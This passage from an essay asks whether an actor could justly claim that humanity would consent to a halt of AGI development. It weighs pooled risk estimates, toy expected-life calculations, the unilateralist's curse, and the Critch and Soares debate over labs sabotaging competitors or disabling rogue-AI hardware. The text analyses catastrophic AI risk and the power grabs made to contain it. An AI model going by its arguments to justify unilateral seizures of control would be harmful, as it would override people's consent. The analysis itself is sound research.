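Suppose the parties would accept a halt only if the risk was above 5 per cent. They would accept it if they averaged the two medians and refuse it if they used the geometric mean of the odds. Pooling all 22 participants' final estimates instead leads to the same conflict.

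| Method | Pooled risk | Result with a 5 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two group medians | 10.1 per cent | Halt |
| Average of all 22 estimates | 12.1 per cent | Halt |
| Median of all 22 estimates | 2.2 per cent | No halt |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the two group medians | 1.7 per cent | No halt |

There are good arguments for both the average and the geometric mean. If the actor thinks that one group has the right figure but has no idea which, the average gives the chance of catastrophe. But the average can depend on whether people pool their estimates before or after learning something new. Suppose they see evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is dangerous as if it is safe. They get 25 per cent if they average before updating and 22 per cent if they update before averaging. The geometric mean gives 4.9 per cent in either order.

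The geometric mean has a different weakness, because one extreme estimate can dominate it. The most sceptical participant ended at 0.0001 per cent. Pooling that figure with 20 per cent gives about 0.045 per cent, and a single estimate of exactly zero would reduce the pool to zero whatever the others believed. The arithmetic mean would be about 10 per cent in both cases, and it is almost the same whether the sceptic puts the risk at one in a thousand or one in a million.

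The average also depends on how much weight each group gets. The researchers recruited 11 people from each side so that the two could argue on equal terms, and the even split was not meant to reflect how humanity divides. If nine people in ten shared the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent and the rest shared the concerned group's 20 per cent, the average would be only 2.1 per cent. Giving experts more weight could raise it again, but then the actor would have to choose the experts.

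The choice between the two methods matters only to parties whose risk threshold is between 1.7 and 10 per cent. The majority in the toy example has a threshold of about 18 per cent, so it would refuse the halt under either method.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People might agree to a halt without agreeing about anything else. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people support the same choice only because they hold opposite beliefs.

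Hana is 90 per cent sure that companies can build AGI, and she is afraid of it. If they can, a halt is worth 10 points to her. If they can't, she loses 20, because she has to live under an enforcer for nothing. Tom is 90 per cent sure that companies can't build AGI, and he wants them to stop wasting electricity. If he is right, a halt is worth 10 points to him. But he is ill, and if companies can build AGI, he loses 20 from a halt, because AGI might have cured him.

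Each expects to gain 7 points, so both agree to the halt. But Hana would agree only if the chance that AGI is possible was above two-thirds, and Tom only if it was below one-third, so no single probability would lead both to agree. If they averaged their estimates to 50 per cent, each would expect to lose 5 points and both would refuse. A poll would count them as two supporters of a halt.

The value of Hana and Tom's agreement to the halt depends on what the actor wants it for. It is poor evidence that the halt is good for both of them, because one of them will lose by it whether or not AGI is possible. It might count for more as permission, because each agreed for their own reasons. But if the actor first corrected their factual errors by telling them whether AGI is possible, one of them would turn against the halt.

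The case also shows why it is hard to combine people's beliefs and values separately. Averaging the probabilities and adding up the points makes the halt look bad for the group, with an expected loss of 10 points, though every member wants it. In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that this difficulty is general. Roughly, no procedure can do all of the following:

- work for any mixture of beliefs and values;
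- base the group's probabilities only on people's probabilities, and its values only on people's values;
- never reject an option that everyone prefers;
- avoid giving one person complete control over the result.

Mongin later proved related results. An actor who wants to combine humanity's beliefs and values separately therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. The most promising one to weaken is respect for unanimity. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed requiring a group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members also agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that the group can then average its members' beliefs and add up their values.

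This solution is reasonable, but it means that even unanimous support for a halt wouldn't always count as humanity's agreement. Likewise, if everyone refused a halt, some because they thought AGI harmless and others because they thought the halt would fail, the actor could dismiss their refusal as spurious. But an actor who dismissed spurious refusals while still counting spurious support would be choosing the result.

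### When the disagreement makes no difference

The dispute about probability may matter less than it seems. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought policymakers should respond to a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die the same way as to a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high". If people who give very different estimates all find the risk unacceptable, the actor doesn't need to know whose estimate is right.

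For everyone to accept a halt whichever estimate they use, everyone's risk threshold has to be below everyone's estimate. The median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, well below the 1 per cent that one of the sceptics called high. People who accept a halt at any risk above 0.1 per cent would therefore accept one at either the sceptics' median or the other group's. But every rule applied behind the veil of ignorance, except maximin, gave a threshold of 4 per cent or more, which is above the sceptics' median.

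The disagreement also doesn't matter if people would refuse a permanent halt on either group's estimate, as they would with the 97 per cent threshold from Bostrom's simplest model. The two medians lead to different answers only if the threshold is between 0.12 and 20 per cent. Several of the thresholds calculated for smaller gains in lifespan are in that range.

A sceptic can also think the risk is too high without wanting a halt. Testing models more carefully is a small burden compared with the loss it might prevent, so a 1 per cent risk may justify it but not a permanent halt.

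Her answer also depends on how much safer a halt would make people. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that by 2030 there would be enforced international agreements to pause AI research for at least six months. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 9 per cent with the pause and about 22 per cent without it. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.09 per cent with the pause and 0.10 per cent without it.

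These figures don't measure the effect of the pause alone, because most participants seem to have also considered how else a world that agreed to a pause would differ. A decisive halt would also last longer and prevent more of the risk. But if the sceptics are right, even a halt that removed all the risk until 2100 would lower the probability of catastrophe by only about one in a thousand, and people would have to weigh that against the cures they gave up and the danger from whoever enforced the halt.

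## Testing whether the answer holds and who may judge it

The other choices in the specification affect whether the dispute about probability changes humanity's answer, so the actor has to work through the dispute and those choices together, in four steps.

1. Before calculating anything, list every option that someone could reasonably defend for each of the six parts.
2. Combine the options into complete specifications.
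3. Work out whether the parties would accept the halt under each one.
4. Call the agreement determinate only if all the answers match.

Combining four probabilities, two groups of parties, two rules of choice and two lengths of halt already gives 32 specifications, and the actor needs agreement under all of them.

### Where the test comes from

The test uses supervaluation, a method philosophers of language apply to vague words. Nobody has settled how few hairs make a man bald, so "Omar is bald" is true or false only if the answer is the same wherever people could acceptably draw the line.

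"Omar is either bald or not bald" is still true, because it holds wherever the line is drawn. In the same way, humanity would either accept a halt or refuse it under any specification that yields an answer. This doesn't establish that there is a fact about which it would do, so an actor can't use it to justify treating yes as the best guess. It makes sense to guess how many hairs Omar has, but not the exact number at which baldness begins.

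"Acceptable" is vague too. Some people would call the sceptics' 0.12 per cent indefensible, and others would say the same of 20 per cent. An actor who has to exclude one of these figures to get a yes should report that, because the conclusion then depends on the reason for excluding it.

In *The Order of Public Reason*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus expects people to keep ranking moral rules differently, but thinks they can often identify a set of rules that everybody prefers to having no rule. He calls these rules eligible. For example, drivers may disagree about whether to keep left or right, but they all prefer either rule to none.

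When the gain from AGI was only nine extra years, Ruth, Omar and Lin all preferred both the negotiated pause and slower development under rules to a race with a 20 per cent risk, so both proposals were eligible. The permanent halt was not eligible, because Ruth preferred the race to it.

If everyone preferred a halt to no halt under every defensible specification, the halt would pass both Gaus's test and the test of determinacy. It would still fail to respect what Enoch calls sovereignty, because nobody would have had a say in it.

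### A five-year halt at four levels of risk

Suppose a five-year halt would remove all the risk from AGI. As in Bostrom's simplest model, AGI that goes well gives everyone 1,400 years of life, and each person faces a constant chance of dying while they wait. Suppose also that the parties care only about expected years of life. The risk without the halt is either one of the adversarial collaboration's two medians, 20 or 0.12 per cent, or one of the values from the two ways of pooling them, about 10 or 1.7 per cent.

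Omar expects about 1,240 years with the halt. Launching AGI now would give him 1,120 years if the risk is 20 per cent and 1,260 if it is 10 per cent, so he accepts the halt in the first case and refuses it in the second. His threshold is about 11 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Lin and 46 per cent for Ruth.

| Risk without the halt | Ruth (8 years left) | Omar (40) | Lin (70) | Majority of the three | Majority including four future people |
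|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Halt | Halt |
| 10 per cent | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | No halt | Halt |
| 1.7 per cent | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | No halt | Halt |
| 0.12 per cent | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | No halt | Halt |

These verdicts are new calculations using Bostrom's formula, and he does not report them himself. Among the living, the majority's answer changes between 20 and 10 per cent, so their agreement is indeterminate. If agreement must be unanimous, the answer is no in every row, because Ruth is too likely to die before the halt ends.

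Assuming that the halt removes all the risk favours the actor, because if some risk remained, every refusal in the table would stand and some acceptances could become refusals. At 10 per cent, for example, Lin accepts only if the halt brings the risk below about 4 per cent.

Assuming a constant death rate, by contrast, weakens the actor's case. Suppose instead that the chance of dying within five years is 30 per cent for Ruth, 1 per cent for Omar and 0.1 per cent for Lin. Ruth still refuses at all four risks, but Omar now accepts at every risk except 0.12 per cent and Lin accepts at all four. A majority of the living therefore accepts the halt in three rows instead of one. The verdict is still indeterminate, though someone who thought the sceptics' figure indefensible could now call it a yes.

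The group could also include people who will be born in 20 years if humanity survives. They lose nothing from a five-year halt, since AGI arrives before they are born either way. If never existing counts as zero years, they accept the halt at any risk above zero, and four of them can outvote Ruth, Omar and Lin in every row. The answer is then a determinate yes, but only for someone who has already decided to count future people and use majority rule.

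Adding up years protects the living more than counting votes does. At a 20 per cent risk, one future person's gain outweighs the combined losses of the three living people. Outweighing those losses takes four future people at a 10 per cent risk, 35 at 1.7 per cent and about 530 at 0.12 per cent, or nearly 180 for every living person. Humanity might have that many descendants. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best for the world if they lower existential risk and future generations count.

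Real people also care about each other. Bostrom points out that an old woman who loves her grandchild might accept a later launch than she would choose for herself. But the grandchild may want AGI sooner for her sake. Bostrom suspects these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Weaker proposals

Even on the constant death rate, a one-year halt that removed all the risk would get six acceptances out of twelve, compared with three for the five-year halt. Ruth, Omar and Lin would all accept it at a risk of 20 per cent, Omar and Lin at 10, and Lin alone at 1.7. Starting from 20 per cent, the halt doesn't have to remove all the risk. Omar accepts if the year brings it below about 18 per cent, and Ruth if it falls below about 9.

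Bostrom assumes that if a pause begins once a system capable of AGI exists, safety research will advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. The figures are guesses about research nobody has done yet, so they give the actor a reason to prefer a short, late halt but no assurance that it would work.

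People who are unsure might accept a halt more readily if they could reverse it. Developers can resume work after an unnecessary halt, but nobody can undo an extinction. The deaths during the halt are irreversible too, so this argument gives Ruth little reason to accept one. A halt that someone can lift may also last longer than intended. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today". A halt that expires unless renewed guards against this better than one that continues until someone ends it.

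A conditional halt ends when the evidence is good enough. In one of Bostrom's models, researchers test a system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. The chance that it fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80 per cent risk fails four times out of five. To see what such tests can establish, suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 80 or 10 per cent and does not change between tests. Three passes in a row leave only about a 1 per cent chance that the risk is 80 per cent. If the two possible risks are instead 20 and 10 per cent, three passes still leave a 41 per cent chance that the risk is 20 per cent.

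Such tests could therefore settle a dispute between people who think AGI is nearly certain to kill everyone and people who think it probably won't. They would do little to settle the dispute in the table, where Omar's answer changes at 11 per cent.

Conditional halts may attract wide support because each side expects the tests to prove it right. A sceptic expects to wait a few months and a pessimist decades. Hana and Tom likewise agreed to a halt only because they held opposite beliefs. A conditional agreement is better than theirs, though, if the sceptic has also accepted what happens when the system keeps failing. Without a fixed pass mark, she has accepted very little. Bostrom warns that sensible safety criteria could be hard to state precisely.

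### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about a halt might still agree on a way to settle the matter, such as a vote. The actor could then claim only that humanity would have agreed to stop until the vote.

Whether this helps depends on what people can foresee. At a 10 per cent risk, a vote among Ruth, Omar and Lin rejects the five-year halt, but a vote that includes delegates for four future people accepts it. If all three know this, Lin wants the delegates included and the other two don't, so their dispute about the halt becomes a dispute about who votes. Holding a vote to settle that dispute would raise the same question of who votes.

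The dispute shrinks when people can't predict the result, or when the same procedure will settle many questions and those who lose on one may win on another. Ruth and Lin might also prefer either kind of vote to letting the strongest party decide. Both procedures would then be eligible in Gaus's terms, and someone could choose between them by lot.

Any procedure also needs a rule for what companies may do before the vote. If they keep working, AGI may arrive first, but if they have to stop, Vera dies waiting. So even people who agree on the vote must also agree on whether work halts or continues for that short period. The one-year results suggest that many would accept a short halt if they thought the risk was 10 per cent or more, but the sceptics have no obvious reason to.

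American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broadly agreed guidelines for continuing the research. The moratorium was short and had a clear purpose. However, the scientists were giving up their own work, so nobody had to guess whether they would consent.

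### Too many possible judges

Even a well-built test needs someone to run it, and several actors may be able to impose a halt. Suppose humanity would in fact refuse, and ten actors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would agree. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35 per cent. The chance that at least one imposes a halt by mistake is therefore 65 per cent. In general, if *N* actors each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance is

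1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every actor is well informed and wants only what is best for everyone, because the actor with the most favourable estimate is the one who acts. The figure is lower if the actors rely on the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, and it falls to 10 per cent if their mistakes are identical.

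One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. At first he told nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

An actor who wants a halt can point out that the unilateralist's curse applies to developers too. If ten companies could each launch AGI, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance of a disastrous launch would be 65 per cent. But imposing a halt alone would still be risky. If three actors could each do so, with the same independent chance of error, the chance of a mistaken halt would be 27 per cent.

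Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that actors in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by pooling their evidence, deferring to existing institutions or holding a vote. An actor who can't communicate with the others should act only after judging that most of those able to act would vote in favour.

That last rule is also a form of hypothetical consent, but the imagined vote restrains the actor. The result depends on who gets a vote. A government that opposed halts may never have built the means to impose one, so a vote among only those able to impose a halt is biased towards halting. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg raise this problem themselves and suggest that everyone affected might need a vote.

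*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, replies that unilateral action has a good record. It quotes the 2016 paper's admission that following its advice throughout history might not have made things better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The 2016 paper answers that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Ellsberg's leak also differs greatly from a decisive halt, because it gave the public information and left it free to respond, while a halt removes a choice from everyone.

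*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all agents as such. Someone who understands the curse can ask why nobody else has acted and treat their restraint as evidence. In the 2016 paper's model, where each agent sees a noisy estimate of an act's value, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, while an agent in a group of four should act only on an estimate of at least 1, the size of the typical error. An actor considering a halt would have to discount its own estimate similarly, and might not know how many others had considered a halt and decided against it.

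### Acting together or alone

Critch thinks a laboratory's plan to shut down its competitors does harm before anyone carries it out. The laboratory has to hire people willing to sabotage the competitors. Employees leave and talk, and competitors who learn of the plan hurry to build AGI first or prepare to strike first. The specification should include these effects, so that people are deciding whether to live in a world where individual laboratories plan to impose a halt on their own, which is less attractive than a single surprise halt.

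Critch prefers a pivotal process in which no institution would have to seize so much power at once. He imagines, for example, a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can disable computers running rogue AI. An AI company could help by demonstrating dangerous capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then support regulation. Critch objects to AGI developers planning to develop and use the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, but not to the ability itself.

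Governments might not respond in time. Critics objected in 2022 that governments had not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though that danger is easier to see than AGI's and far less money is at stake. Someone would also have to run Critch's network and deal with countries that refused to take part.

Soares would welcome a competent worldwide effort to prevent the catastrophe, but he doesn't expect one, and he thinks the responsibility falls to whoever can prevent it. He agrees that a small group must not decide humanity's future. He thinks such a group should end the immediate danger and then hand over to a process that lets people's moral views develop. He compares permanently imposing today's values to letting the ancient Romans fix theirs for all time.

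This means the actor has to claim only that humanity would agree to a stop followed by a return of control, not to the actor's vision of the future. But the actor still decides when the danger is over and which process takes control, and people who die in the meantime never get a say. Soares is hopeful partly because the researchers he knows want to avoid dictating the future. Their intentions are some evidence, but outsiders can't check them, and having power may change them.

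Critch and Soares disagree mainly about whether institutions can act in time. If institutions can, a lone actor can't justify acting by appealing to an emergency. If they can't, Soares's argument supports the shortest stop that would let institutions take over from that actor. This is a weaker proposal than the permanent halt and more likely to win agreement.

### Signs of a self-serving specification

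Outsiders can't read an actor's motives, but they can read the specification. Several features should make them suspicious.

- The actor started with the conclusion and changed the parties or the rule until the answer was yes.
- The only alternative is an unrestrained race, though the actor has the power to arrange something milder.
- The parties use the actor's own estimate of the risk, with no calculation for a lower one.
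- Idealisation corrects people who underestimate the danger but leaves those who exaggerate it alone.
- The halt exempts the actor's own systems, or ends only when the actor chooses.
- Everyone who would refuse turns out to be irrational or selfish.
- The actor can't name any finding that would have changed the answer to no.

None of these proves bad faith. An honest actor might compare a halt only with a race because talks have failed. That actor could show evidence of the failure, and should be willing to let an opponent add specifications to the list before anyone calculates the answers.

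Outsiders can also allow the same choice of assumptions to a developer who wants to launch AGI without asking anyone. At a 10 per cent risk, the developer could count only living people, apply majority rule and assume 1,400 extra years of life, then announce that humanity would have agreed to the launch. If the actor objects that the developer picked those assumptions for convenience, he needs a better reason for choosing the opposite ones.
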